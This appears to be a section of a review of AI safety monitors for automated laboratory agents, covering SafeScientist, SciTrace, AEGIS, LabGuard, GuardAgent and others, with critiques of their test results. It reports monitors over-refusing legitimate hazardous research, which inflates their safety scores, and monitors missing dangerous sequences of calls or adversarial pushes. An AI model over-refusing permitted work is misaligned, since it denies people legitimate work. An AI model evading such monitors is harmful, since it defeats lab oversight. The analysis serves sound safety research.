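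A high rejection rate can also mean that the monitor is blocking legitimate work. In 60 of the tasks, the user means no harm but could cause some by accident, and another 60 are neutral tasks that are hazardous to carry out. The monitor must have rejected at least 88 of these 120 tasks, even if it rejected all 120 of the others. Some may deserve a refusal, but laboratories routinely do hazardous work legitimately, with precautions. The second checker has a "warning" label for risky research that is still worth pursuing.

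Refusals inflate SafeScientist's safety scores. On 20 biology tasks, it scored 4.83 out of 5 with its prompt monitor and 3.30 without, while two earlier systems scored 2.45. But the monitor rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and each rejection automatically counted as a 5. The papers from the other two tasks must therefore have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor. The rest of the system does seem to have helped, since 3.30 is well above 2.45.

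In 120 tasks with simulated instruments, the tool-use monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 43.3% to 50.0%. When another agent deliberately pushed for dangerous settings, the monitor raised that share from 5.8% to 47.5%, but about half of the calls were still unsafe. The collaboration monitor's scores are not usable evidence because the caption of the results table describes every value as a placeholder.

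### Judging a series of steps

If SafeScientist's prompt monitor detects a possible danger but lets the request through, the tool-use monitor does not receive the warning. The tool-use monitor approves or rejects each call in isolation, but a dangerous project can consist entirely of calls that look harmless.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang et al., 2026) extends SafeScientist to deal with this. It tracks risk throughout the project on a five-level scale from safe to blocked. The overall level is that of the most serious warning so far, and it rises one step further if certain kinds of warning occur together. Before each tool call, a language model checks whether the original request is harmful, whether the call is safe by itself, and whether it forms a dangerous series with the earlier calls. SciTrace then allows, changes or blocks the call, and suggests a safer alternative where it can.

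In one biology task, an agent made three requests for information about a disease-causing organism. SafeScientist's monitor approved all three. SciTrace blocked the third because of what the three together could lead to, and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o rated the whole series of calls unsafe. SciTrace detected 63 of them, a recall of 0.79. It detected 13 of 16 in chemistry and 15 of 18 in biology, but only 9 of 14 in information science, where the danger more often came from combining private data.

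GPT-4o's verdicts are an imperfect standard. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry and about 0.62 in physics and materials science.

The precision of SciTrace's alarms is harder to judge, because SciSafetyBench contains only risky tasks. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, a typical dangerous series of tasks in chemistry and biology involves retrieving information, planning a synthesis and then optimising the result. Ordinary drug research follows the same pattern. A fair test would include many legitimate projects of this kind and measure how often the monitor interrupts them. The extra checks also made each run 37% to 44% slower.

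For the same reason, SciGuard keeps a history of each user's requests to detect repeated or escalating questions about one hazard. The main tests by He and colleagues use single requests, so they do not measure how well this works.

### Weighing refusals against misses

Missing a dangerous request can lead to serious harm, which is a good reason to accept many false alarms. But there can be a lot of them, because almost all requests in a normal laboratory are legitimate.

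SciGuard refused none of 115 legitimate questions, but with a sample that small, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. If a laboratory's agents received 10,000 legitimate requests and 10 harmful ones a year, a monitor with that refusal rate would stop 260 legitimate requests. If it also caught 9 of the 10 harmful ones, only 9 of its 269 alarms, or about 3%, would be correct.

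Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take a person about 45 hours a year. Many laboratories could spare that time to stop nine dangerous projects. If nobody reviewed the alarms, 260 pieces of legitimate work would stop, and chemists might start working outside the monitored system. Some refusals also create danger, for example when someone needs to know how to clean up a toxic spill.

The refusal rate will depend heavily on the kind of work. SciGuard's 115 questions covered common topics, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Li and colleagues wrote 600 harder ones that use the same alarming words as harmful questions but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. A laboratory that studies toxic substances would learn more from a test like Li's, ideally one that includes the laboratory's own past requests.

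### Checks by suppliers and cloud laboratories

A monitoring agent works mostly with text and protects only the system it runs on. Companies that supply materials or run experiments for customers can check things that the agent cannot.

Suppliers can check a customer's identity. A user can tell an agent that they work at a university, but a supplier can contact the university, ask for a licence and deliver only to a registered address. These checks don't prove that the customer's purpose is good, but they make a false story harder to maintain and leave a named person responsible for the order.

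Suppliers can also screen the product itself. A company that makes synthetic DNA must know the exact sequence ordered, so it can compare that sequence with those of dangerous organisms, whatever the customer says about its use. If the company refuses the order, the material never reaches the laboratory, even if the laboratory has no monitor or its monitor approved the project.

A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, can review both the procedure and the materials. Bran and colleagues say that human operators and expert chemists exercise "a heavy level of review and control" on automated chemistry platforms. In the GPT-5 protein experiments, for instance, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols and prepared the reagents, so they had a chance to notice anything suspicious.

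Automatic review at a cloud laboratory may check only whether the robot can run a procedure. The IBM platform that ChemCrow used, for example, reported faults such as too little solvent, and ChemCrow revised its procedures until they passed. To also screen for purpose, the operator would have to identify the product and ask why the customer wants it.

Suppliers can also miss dangerous requests. An order for a common solvent reveals almost nothing about the experiment, and the supplier normally sees neither the plan nor the conversation that led to it. The laboratory's monitor has access to both, so it can more easily notice when ordinary materials are part of a dangerous project.

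## Reviewing an experimental protocol before it runs

After a request passes screening, the acting agent writes a protocol, which can contain mistakes such as a wrong volume or a missing stirring step. A language model can check the protocol for these before any equipment runs. It reads the protocol as text or code, compares it with the user's request or with written rules, and either corrects the protocol or returns a verdict.

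Two systems from 2026 review experimental protocols before they run. In AutoLabs, the system that writes a protocol also revises it, while AEGIS uses a separate model call to judge finished code against a list of rules.

### How AutoLabs reviews its own work

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built AutoLabs for the Big Kahuna, a workstation that dispenses, heats, stirs and filters samples. PNNL (2026) estimates that this kind of automation allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as working by hand. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a supervising agent divides the job among five others. These agents clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add operations such as heating, and write out the final steps. Software that mostly follows fixed rules then converts the steps into a file for the robot.

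The agents get the robot's limits only from the text of their lengthy standing instructions, and no formal schema enforces them. According to the *AutoLabs* preprint, for example, 20 mL vials come only in trays of 8, and 8 mL vials only in trays of 24. One of the test experiments calls for eight samples of 10 mL each. An agent that chose the 24-vial tray would try to put 10 mL into 8 mL vials.

Gihan Panapitiya, who led the project, told the trade magazine R&D World that a language model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grows longer. Splitting the work among several agents reduces this problem because each starts with its own short set of instructions. The team also added a final agent that checks the finished steps in one of two ways.

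In a *guided* check, the software puts a series of narrow questions to the language model, each about a type of mistake that the team had often seen. After each question, the model can rewrite the steps. The questions cover seven topics:

- whether the protocol adds each chemical in as few steps as possible
- whether solids are in milligrams and liquids in microlitres
- whether heating, stirring and mixing last long enough
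- whether the tray fits the vials, and the positions are consistent
- whether the solvents suit the chemicals, and their volumes are right
- whether transfers between trays name the correct source and destination
- whether each addition has the right label, such as "Powder" for a solid

In an *unguided* check, the model gets the whole procedure at once, along with the standing instructions and the full conversation with the user. It looks for mistakes of any kind and returns a yes or no on whether the steps need changing, its reasons, and a corrected version. If it made changes, it reviews the new version, for up to five rounds.

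Both kinds of check edit the protocol directly, so a bad correction gets in as easily as a good one. A person still has to approve the steps before the robot runs them.

### The AutoLabs tests

The PNNL team tested AutoLabs on five experiments, for which they had written correct protocols of 6 to 21 steps. In the easiest, the robot prepares calibration samples by dissolving different amounts of naphthalene in methanol. In the second, it prepares a set of battery electrolytes. The other three were syntheses, and the hardest involved several reaction times and moving vials between trays.

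The study compared five arrangements, which differed in whether they used one agent or several and in which language models they ran on: GPT-4o, o3-mini (which reasons step by step before answering), or a mixture. Each arrangement ran in four versions (alone, with calculation tools, with tools and guided checks, and with tools and unguided checks), making 20 configurations. Each configuration ran ten times on each of five experiments, producing 1,000 protocols in total. Whenever an agent asked a question, the software told it to use its best judgement.

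*AutoLabs* scores each protocol in two ways. One is an F1 score for the steps, which combines precision (the share of the agent's steps that also appear in the expert's protocol) and recall (the share of the expert's steps that the agent included). Both methods rate the protocol, so they don't directly measure how many errors a check caught.

The other score measures errors in the amounts. For every chemical in every vial, the software takes the difference between the agent's amount and the expert's:

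error = √(mean of the squared differences) ÷ (largest expert amount − smallest expert amount)

A low average error can hide a serious mistake in an ingredient used in small amounts. If the expert's amounts range from 0 to 1,500 microlitres, a score of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of 45 microlitres. That would hardly matter for a vial that is mostly water, but one of the syntheses needs only 100 microlitres of catalyst solution per vial, and an error of 45 there could ruin the reaction.

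### What the self-checks fixed and what they added

Guided checks mainly improved the steps, raising the F1 score in every configuration that ran fully on o3-mini and for a single agent on GPT-4o. The team credits them with reducing omissions and misordered steps. A single o3-mini agent with tools and guided checks had the highest average F1, about 0.87. The same setup with several agents had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03.

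Unguided checks were better at correcting amounts. They reduced the error by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for every other arrangement, compared with the same agents without tools or checks.

In the electrolyte experiment, some 500-microlitre samples need 0.2% ethylene carbonate, which is 1 microlitre of the compound. The user supplies it as a 1% solution, so the robot has to dispense 100 microlitres of that solution. GPT-4o tended to treat the solution as pure ethylene carbonate. Dispensing only 1 microlitre of the solution would give the sample a hundredth of the intended amount. A review that checked only whether every step was present and in the right order would miss this mistake.

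The comparison between the two checks is not entirely fair, because the unguided check always ran on o3-mini, even when the agents that wrote the protocol ran on GPT-4o. Its advantage with amounts may therefore come as much from the stronger model as from the open-ended instructions. Switching the agents themselves from GPT-4o to o3-mini reduced the error by 75% for a single agent and 83% for a group.

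Unguided checks also made the steps worse, with lower F1 scores than the same agents had without checks. This was mainly because the reviewing model split one addition of water into several, although the instructions asked for as few steps as possible. The total amount of water was often still correct, so the extra steps did not necessarily harm the chemistry, but they gave the robot more work. Guided checks did not always prevent this. Among the groups that mixed the two language models, only the one with guided checks added many needless water steps.

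Some of the lost F1 is due to the scoring method. The F1 score doesn't depend on amounts or the order of steps, but any step that isn't in the expert's protocol counts as an error, even a harmless extra addition of water. The team measured agreement on order separately, and a sound protocol can score poorly on that measure too. In the third experiment, the expert added water and ammonia first and the agents added them last, but both orders are valid. When the team changed the reference to the agents' order, the average agreement on order rose from 0.61 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

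### Mistakes that a second look does not repair

A review cannot reliably restore information that the user never gave. Some experiment descriptions deliberately left out values. When a description mentioned mixing but gave no speed, the agents usually included the step but often chose a different speed from the expert's. In some experiments, the agents omitted about half of the expected temperature settings, mainly because they left out the final step that cools the tray to 25 °C. When another experiment's description explicitly asked for this step, the agents almost always included it.

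Calculation tools can introduce errors. One AutoLabs tool determines the concentration of a solution from its name. In the third experiment, an agent entered the name "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the tool returned the wrong concentration. The arithmetic was correct for the input, so repeating the calculation would not expose the error. A reviewer would have to compare the input with the user's description.

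Letting the agents consult validated protocols from three similar experiments did not reliably help. It raised the F1 score by 0.044 on average in a group of agents without tools or checks. In a group with tools and guided checks, F1 fell by 0.024 and the errors in amounts grew. The researchers suggest that the older protocols sometimes introduced irrelevant or conflicting details.

Human reviewers also had mixed results. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the agents' questions but did not correct their mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were worse than when the agents used their own judgement. An engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the protocols, but overlooked missing stirring commands in one experiment and caps assigned to the wrong tray in another. The engineer was better at spotting mistakes in the calculations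 and the overall design. Only one such engineer took part, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general.

All five experiments ran in the robot's simulation mode, in which the arms do not move. The instruction files for the first four always loaded into the robot's software, and those for the fifth occasionally caused problems. Only the two easiest experiments, the calibration samples and the electrolytes, ran on the physical robot. The other three were syntheses, so AutoLabs provides no evidence that a reviewed protocol produces the intended reaction.

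### Rule-guided review in AEGIS

The same robot commands can be right in one experiment and wrong in another. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that takes the type of experiment into account. The team, mostly from Argonne National Laboratory, built it for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that runs Python programs. One layer of AEGIS reviews the code before a run. The second layer, covered in a later section, monitors the pipette through a camera.

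One of its rules concerns the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA called the template. Each run includes a blank control, a well with every ingredient except the template. If the blank produces a signal, something has contaminated the experiment.

Suppose the robot uses one pipette tip to put template into a sample well and then touches the blank with the same tip. The tip may carry over a trace of DNA, which can be enough to produce a signal because, with perfect doubling, 30 rounds of copying turn one molecule into about a billion. The researcher can no longer tell whether the signals in the other wells are real. The robot finishes the run without reporting an error, because every movement was possible and every volume was right.

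The mistake can be hard to find in the code. OT-2 programs control tip changes with a setting called `new_tip`. If the programmer leaves it out, the robot uses a default, and a single command can then use the same tip for several wells. The reviewer sees no instruction to reuse a tip, so they have to know the default, follow the loop that lists the wells, and notice that one of them is the blank.

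AEGIS gives a language model three things in a single call:

1. **The rules.** There are 22, each with an identifier, a statement in plain language, a level of severity and the type of experiment to which it applies. PCR-2, for example, requires a fresh tip between every template and the blank. Some rules also include hints about what the violation looks like in code.
2. **A reference for the robot's programming interface.** It explains what the commands for moving liquid do and how the robot handles tips, so the model does not have to rely on what it remembers about Opentrons code.
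3. **The protocol's code.**

The model first identifies the type of experiment the code performs and rates its confidence. Then it checks each rule and lists any violations and the wells involved. Finally, it returns a pass or fail. Setty and colleagues do all of this in one call because separate stages could lose information, such as a default setting that affects a later command.

The rules cover five types of experiment, including PCR, serial dilution and a common protein measurement called the Bradford assay. In a Bradford assay, the robot must dispense the reference samples from weakest to strongest, so that any liquid left in the tip has little effect on the next sample. In a drug test on cells, the control wells must not receive the drug. A laboratory can cover a new type of experiment by adding rules to a file, without changing the software.

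### Testing AEGIS on 24 protocols

Setty and colleagues collected 11 protocols that they believed to be correct from Opentrons' tutorials and public library. They made another 13 by planting one error in each, such as a shared tip, a missing ingredient or a dilution in the wrong direction. Five language models then reviewed all 24 protocols, with and without the 22 rules. The models had the programming reference in both cases.

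Every model caught all 13 planted errors, even without the rules. The models also correctly flagged two tutorials that had been assumed correct but reused a tip where they should not have. The researchers therefore relabeled the set as 15 faulty protocols and 9 sound ones, and the table uses these corrected labels.

| Language model | False alarms with rules | F1 with rules | False alarms without rules | F1 without rules |
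|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 6 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 0.94 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |

The F1 scores follow from these counts. With rules, Claude Opus 4 raised 16 alarms, of which 15 were correct. Its precision was 15/16, or 0.94, its recall was 1, and its F1 was 0.97. (o4-mini's score without rules is slightly lower than six false alarms would explain, and fits a miss on one of the two faulty tutorials.)

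Nemotron is free to download and did as well as the best commercial models, so a laboratory may not need a paid service to review protocols. It took about 57 seconds per protocol on a free server, compared with 6 seconds for GPT-4o, but that delay matters little before a run of several hours.

Setty and colleagues also tried fixed code that searched for the rule violations without a language model. It missed 5 of the 15 faulty protocols and had an F1 of 0.74. Detecting the errors in four of these required following the program from one part to another, for example through a loop that relied on a default tip setting. The fifth was one of the faulty tutorials, whose code matched none of the search patterns.

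In a separate test, Claude Opus found all eight errors in three protocols, each of which contained two or three. It also pointed out that the errors would cause contamination.

### Why the rules mainly reduce false alarms

The rules could improve recall only slightly, because the models already caught the planted errors without them. Using the same pipette tip for a template and a blank is a well-known mistake, and the models' training data probably included many descriptions of it.

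The rules changed what counted as a fault. Without them, the model had to set its own standard for a good protocol and could object to anything unusual. GPT-4o marked 23 of the 24 protocols as failing this way. With the rules, an objection had to match one of 22 written statements, and most of the doubtful objections disappeared. The unguided checks in AutoLabs had a similar weakness, as a model with open-ended instructions made unnecessary changes.

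The remaining false alarms came from misreading the code. Claude Opus flagged a protocol that picked up and dropped each tip with separate commands, an uncommon style that still gives every transfer a fresh tip.

F1 understates how much the rules helped, because 15 of the 24 test protocols were faulty. A checker that rejected all 24 without reading them would have a precision of 15/24, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. GPT-4o without rules scored only slightly higher, at 0.79. The fixed code scored lower, at 0.74, but was more useful in one respect, since its score implies only two false alarms.

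In a working laboratory, most protocols are probably sound. Suppose that 10 in every 100 contain a fault and that the checker catches them all. At the rates in the table, a model with rules would also raise 10 to 30 false alarms, so between a quarter and a half of its alarms would be correct. Without rules, it would raise 30 to 80 false alarms, and as few as one alarm in nine would be correct. Nine sound protocols are too few to estimate these rates well, but the results suggest that even a checker with an F1 of 0.97 can raise as many false alarms as real ones.

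Setty and colleagues call the remaining errors harmless because the checker is too cautious rather than too lenient. A single false alarm before a run does little harm, but after dozens of them people could start approving protocols without reading the warnings.

### Errors that no rule covers

Each of the 13 planted errors broke a rule that the checker had been given. The researchers say they tested coverage of those rules, and they do not claim that AEGIS can find arbitrary errors. The two faulty tutorials are a slightly harder test because nobody planted their errors, but the rules already covered tip reuse.

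Existing rules may not cover a laboratory's most troublesome mistakes. In the GPT-5 protein experiments, for example, a unit conversion error filled a whole plate with glucose and ribose. Those experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which is not among the five types of experiment that AEGIS covers, so somebody would have to write suitable rules before AEGIS could check such a protocol.

Setty and colleagues expect the system to cope with unfamiliar experiments, because a model without rules raises too many alarms instead of missing faults. The evidence for this is thin, because the test without rules used the same familiar errors, and a model that rejects almost every protocol will catch almost every error by default. A model that has rules for only part of an experiment may also behave differently from one that has none. It could find no violation of the rules it has and approve a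 protocol with a fault they don't cover.

A more informative test would remove one rule at a time. If the model still caught a shared tip after PCR-2 was removed and the other 21 rules were kept, that would be some evidence that it can detect faults the list doesn't cover. The test would be better still if people who had never seen the rules supplied the faulty protocols.

### Choosing between self-review and rules

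An AEGIS verdict names the broken rule and the wells involved, so a person can verify it quickly. AutoLabs returns a revised protocol, so the user has to compare versions to see what the check changed. The AutoLabs team scored only the finished protocols, so the results don't show how many mistakes the checks found and how many they missed. Both numbers are available for AEGIS, though from a small test.

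The unguided self-review in AutoLabs has an important advantage over AEGIS because it reads the conversation with the user and can notice when a protocol does something other than what the user asked. AEGIS reads only the code, so a protocol that dilutes the wrong sample with perfect technique could pass all 22 of its rules. But if an agent misread the request early in the conversation and the user did not object, a reviewer that reads the conversation may accept the same misreading.

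A laboratory could use both, with self-review to check the protocol against the request and a separate call to check the code against the rules. Running the two on different language models may help, although different models can miss the same errors. Neither review can replace a simulation of the run, which a later section covers.

### What models know about laboratory hazards

The checks in AutoLabs and AEGIS mostly concern whether an experiment will work. Some of the mistakes they look for are also dangerous, such as leaving a tray hot after a reaction. But neither set of checks systematically covers fire, toxic gas or pressure. If nobody has written rules for these hazards, the reviewing model has to identify them from its training.

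LabSafety Bench tests whether language models and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can identify hazards in laboratory work. Such tests are useful because a fluent answer can lead researchers to overestimate a model's understanding.

*Safe-SDL*, the February 2026 proposal for laboratory safety controls, reports that LabSafety Bench shows "significant safety failures" in the models of the time, and concludes that laboratories need safety mechanisms outside the model. Models released since then may do better, so a laboratory should test the model it plans to use. Even if that model does much better, there is still a case for outside mechanisms, because a model that knows about a hazard can overlook it in a long protocol. In a milder version of this problem, AutoLabs' agents added extra water steps against their written instructions.

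Written questions also leave out hazards that depend on what is on the bench. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer test, evaluates models from the viewpoint of the person or robot doing the work. It measures whether a model recognises hazards and makes safe decisions at several levels of risk. Its developers note that laboratory hazards, such as transparent glassware, are often hard to see and that the damage is usually irreversible. A protocol reviewer that reads only text cannot notice a glass beaker in the path of a robot arm.

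The most relevant test for protocol review would combine these hazard questions with Setty and colleagues' method. Researchers could plant dangerous steps, such as heating a sealed vial of solvent, in otherwise sound protocols and count how many the model flags without a hint. They would also need protocols that use the same chemicals safely, to test whether the model can tell safe protocols from dangerous ones.

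## Turning written safety rules into automatic checks

Laboratories write their safety rules for people. A manual may forbid mixing two substances, and a chemist knows that pouring, pipetting and rinsing can all mix them. For software that controls a robot, someone has to specify which commands the rule covers, what the software should look up before each command, and what it should do if the command would break the rule.

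AEGIS leaves that interpretation to a language model, which rereads the written rules for every protocol. Another approach is to translate each rule into code in advance and run the code before every command. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each rule in two steps. A language model uses the written rule to fill in a form with six fields, and conventional software turns the form into a check. No language model is used while the experiment is running, so the check always gives the same result for the same command under the same conditions.

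### From a sentence to a verdict

One of LabGuard's rules for hydrochloric acid reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach. The form for this rule looks like this:

| Field | What it settles | Value for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Which kind of check to use | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Which materials to track | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
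| Action scope | Which commands trigger the check | Pour, transfer, mix |
| State predicate | What must be true before the command runs | The destination does not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | How serious a violation is | High |
| Intervention | What to do about a violation | Block the command |

The sentence mentions neither pouring nor a destination container, so the language model has to supply both.

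Software then checks that the form is complete, that each value is one of the permitted ones, and that the laboratory's register contains the substances. If the form passes, the constraint type selects a ready-made function from a library, and the other fields provide its settings. The function for incompatible substances uses a table in which each substance *a* has a list, inc(*a*), of substances that must not touch it:

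compatible(*a*, *b*) = 1 if *b* is not in inc(*a*) and *a* is not in inc(*b*); otherwise 0

A pair therefore counts as incompatible if either substance's list includes the other.

Suppose that a beaker contains hydrochloric acid, a flask contains bleach, and the robot's controller proposes to pour the beaker into the flask.

1. LabGuard selects every check whose action scope includes pouring.
2. It reads the current laboratory state, which here covers the containers and the robot.
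3. The incompatibility check looks up the acid and the bleach, and finds that they must not mix.
4. LabGuard blocks the command before the robot moves, and logs the event.

If the flask were empty, the command would pass, and LabGuard would record that the flask now contains acid. A later command to pour bleach into the flask would fail. If the robot only lifted the beaker, the incompatibility check would not run, because lifting is outside the check's scope.

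LabGuard can also modify commands, mostly those for movement. For example, it can slow a robot arm joint to 80% of its maximum speed and let the rest of the motion go ahead.

### How well the model fills in the form

Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules. They took 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the PubChem database and 20 from chemical safety references, and experts wrote the other 50 for robot controllers. Rewording the rules expanded the set to 812 examples. Five people with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed each example, and at least three had to agree on its label.

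The examples cover 15 constraint types. Chemical incompatibility is the most common, with 132 examples, followed by equipment checks with 100 and the order of steps with 80. Limits on force and on the robot's workspace have only 20 each.

The team used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the best version, called the hybrid, fixed text patterns help identify the substances. To test the hybrid on unfamiliar writing, the team trained it on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. It chose the action scope fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.79, but reproduced the exact state predicate for only 23% of the rules. With credit for partial matches, the score was 37%. Even this score can penalise a correct answer, such as "80 < temp" where the label has "temp > 80".

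A wrong predicate matters more for some rules than for others. For incompatible substances, the constraint type and the table determine most of what the check does. For a temperature limit, the predicate contains the limit. If the model wrote 180 °C instead of 80 °C, the check would run at the right moment but allow a dangerous temperature.

### The replay test

To measure what the checks catch, Yang and colleagues scripted 100 scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, and replayed them through the compiled checks.

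| Source of the forms | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Fixed text patterns | 34 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Correct labels from people | 54 | 4 | 0.93 |

The hybrid scored the same as the fine-tuned model alone. Even the robot without a safety layer was credited with seven catches, so the net gain from the model's forms was 34 scenarios. Simple text patterns achieved most of that gain.

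Checks from the model's forms missed 29 unsafe scenarios. In 13 of them, the correct labels would have caught the hazard, so the error was in the model's translation. The other 16 needed kinds of check that LabGuard did not have, so a better language model would not help with those. For example, LabGuard can compare a flask's current temperature with a limit, but it has no function for estimating how much heat the unreacted reagent could still produce.

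The scenarios may also be easier than real work. When the team used forms for rules from unfamiliar sources, the hybrid's catch rate was 58.2%, compared with 58.6% in the table, even though its predicate score fell from 87.5 to 20.4 out of 100. Most scenarios therefore seem to depend on running the right kind of check at the right time, and very little on the exact condition. A harder test would include more borderline cases, such as 85 °C when the limit is 80 °C.

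### What the fall in unsafe events measures

The paper's most prominent result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% is the rate with checks compiled from the output of Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning. Both figures are for a robot with checks, so the fall shows the benefit of a better translator rather than the benefit of adding checks to an unguarded robot.

Checks based on fixed text patterns allowed unsafe events in 34.2% of simulated episodes, a lower rate than with the untuned model. With the hybrid, almost a quarter of episodes still contained an unsafe event.

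In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues compared robots with and without LabGuard on 14 tasks in a simulator called LabUtopia. The controller had learned each task from about 50 demonstrations. With LabGuard, the controller's success rate rose slightly on every task, and LabGuard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps. But some of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Success at pouring, for instance, rose from 50% to 57%, with standard deviations of 15 and 12 percentage points.

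This experiment shows that the checks don't hinder the robot, but it provides little evidence about safety. The guarded robot averaged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode, depending on the task, as logged by the safety layer, which could log only violations that its own checks recognised. The unguarded robot had no such log for comparison.

The exception was a pouring test that deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour from a weak controller. Here the team scored both robots after the runs. LabGuard raised the success rate from 10% to 40% (3 to 12 of 30 episodes) and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The main text describes the judge as independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, the scoring replayed each episode through the same compiled-monitor checker. This makes the two robots comparable, but the violation count leaves out any hazard that LabGuard's checks do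 not cover.

Most of the improvement in the pouring test also came from a part of LabGuard that does not depend on translated rules. This part, a filter with fixed limits on the arm's speed and joint positions, raised the success rate to 30% and cut violations to 0.9 when it ran alone.

All of this took place in simulation. A system in a real laboratory has to infer each container's contents from sensors and records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish safety on physical equipment.

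### Writing a new check for every request

LabGuard translates each rule once, whereas GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes new checking code for each request to the agent it monitors. GuardAgent receives the written safety rules, a description of the monitored agent, the user's request, and a log of the monitored agent's reasoning and proposed action.

A language model first writes a plan that identifies the relevant rule and the parts of the log to compare with it. It then turns the plan into code, using worked examples and a toolbox of human-written functions. Software runs the code, which either allows the action or denies it with a reason. If the code crashes, the model can try to repair it up to three times.

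The team made two sets of test cases, each with roughly equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions:

- **EICU-AC** has 316 questions for an agent that searches a hospital database. Physicians, nurses and administrators may each see different parts of it.
- **Mind2Web-SC** has 200 tasks for an agent that uses websites, with six rules, such as that a user without a driving licence cannot rent a car.

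Tested with each of four language models, GuardAgent correctly judged 98.4% to 99.1% of the hospital cases and 83.5% to 93.0% of the web cases. Its recall on the web cases varied much more, from 0.69 to 0.94, and with the weakest model it missed 31 of the 100 forbidden actions.

The models were more accurate when they wrote code to check actions than when they judged the actions directly. Direct judgment was 92.1% to 98.4% accurate on the hospital cases and 76.5% to 82.5% accurate on the web cases. In one hospital case, a nurse's question required both medication and diagnosis records, but nurses had no access to diagnoses. The model that judged directly added diagnoses to the nurse's list of permitted records and approved the request. GuardAgent's code compared the request with the actual list and denied it.

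The study does not show whether GuardAgent is better than code written by people. In the comparison called "hardcoded safety rules", the team added written instructions to the monitored agent's prompt rather than code. A programmer could write a table of roles and permitted records for the hospital in an afternoon. GuardAgent's toolbox already contained a function for checking access, and when the team removed the relevant functions and examples, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.8%.

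GuardAgent performed worst on a rule that restricts searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries. The rule covers many kinds of request, and GPT-4 did not always recognise that it applied. Laboratory rules can be just as broad. A rule about flammable solvents applies to a command that mentions only ethanol, so the checker has to recognise that ethanol is a flammable solvent.

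Xiang and colleagues did not test GuardAgent in a laboratory, where it would be too slow for some tasks. In LabGuard's pouring test, the controller took about 20 steps per second, and a language model could not write code for each step that quickly. GuardAgent would be better suited to decisions that allow more time, such as whether a user may start a particular procedure.

### Hand-written rules on real robot arms

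One advantage of RABIT, the rule checker for the Hein Lab, is that it has been tested on physical equipment. Wattoo and colleagues translated its rules by hand. They sorted the equipment into four types: containers, robot arms, dosing systems, and "action devices" such as heaters and shakers, so a rule about one type covers every device of that type.

In code, the rule about open doors is a simple check that the recorded door status is 1 before an arm can move inside. To set up RABIT, a laboratory lists its devices and their positions, doors and commands in configuration files.

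The team tested RABIT in a simulator, on a testbed and in the Hein Lab. The testbed has two inexpensive robot arms that work among cardboard and toy versions of the laboratory's equipment, so a crash does little damage. Systopia, the research group that built the testbed, describes the routines on its *Robotic Arm Testbed* page. In one, an arm places a vial in a dosing device, waits for the substance, and carries the vial to a shaker.

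The researchers deliberately broke each rule in the simulator and on the testbed, and RABIT detected every violation. The harder test, with the 16 planted faults, used the testbed's scripts.

One of the planted faults made the two arms collide. RABIT missed it because each arm used its own coordinates, and converting them to a shared system produced an average error of 3 cm. The researchers left this error in place and added stricter rules that RABIT could check without a shared system: either only one arm moves at a time, or each stays on its own side of a virtual wall. These rules also forbid many harmless movements.

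In the Hein Lab, one researcher set up RABIT on the real equipment after half an hour of training. Entering the details took about three hours, and the team spent another four correcting them. One position had a minus sign instead of a plus sign, which would have made RABIT check the wrong location. The researcher then attempted several unsafe actions, such as lowering the arm too far when it picked up a vial and dispensing more solid than a vial could hold. RABIT caught all of them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the team had suggested some of the actions and the researcher already knew how RABIT worked.

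RABIT added about 0.03 seconds to each command, or 2 seconds when it also simulated the arm's path. Wattoo and colleagues visited a second laboratory at the university, where they did not run RABIT but found that most devices fitted their four types. Some, including devices that perform several actions at once, did not fit well.

### Hazards outside the rules

A correct check can still miss a hazard. LabGuard treats any pair of substances missing from its incompatibility table as compatible, so it allows any dangerous mixture that the table omits.

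*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the opposite default in a rule for a household robot. AgentSpec is a small programming language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. When the robot is about to pour, the rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Because anything not on the list is off limits, nobody has to think of laptops in advance.

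A laboratory could similarly allow only approved mixtures. That would suit routine testing, where the same mixtures recur every day. In research, many mixtures are new, so the rule would interrupt a large share of the work, and people would have to approve each exception.

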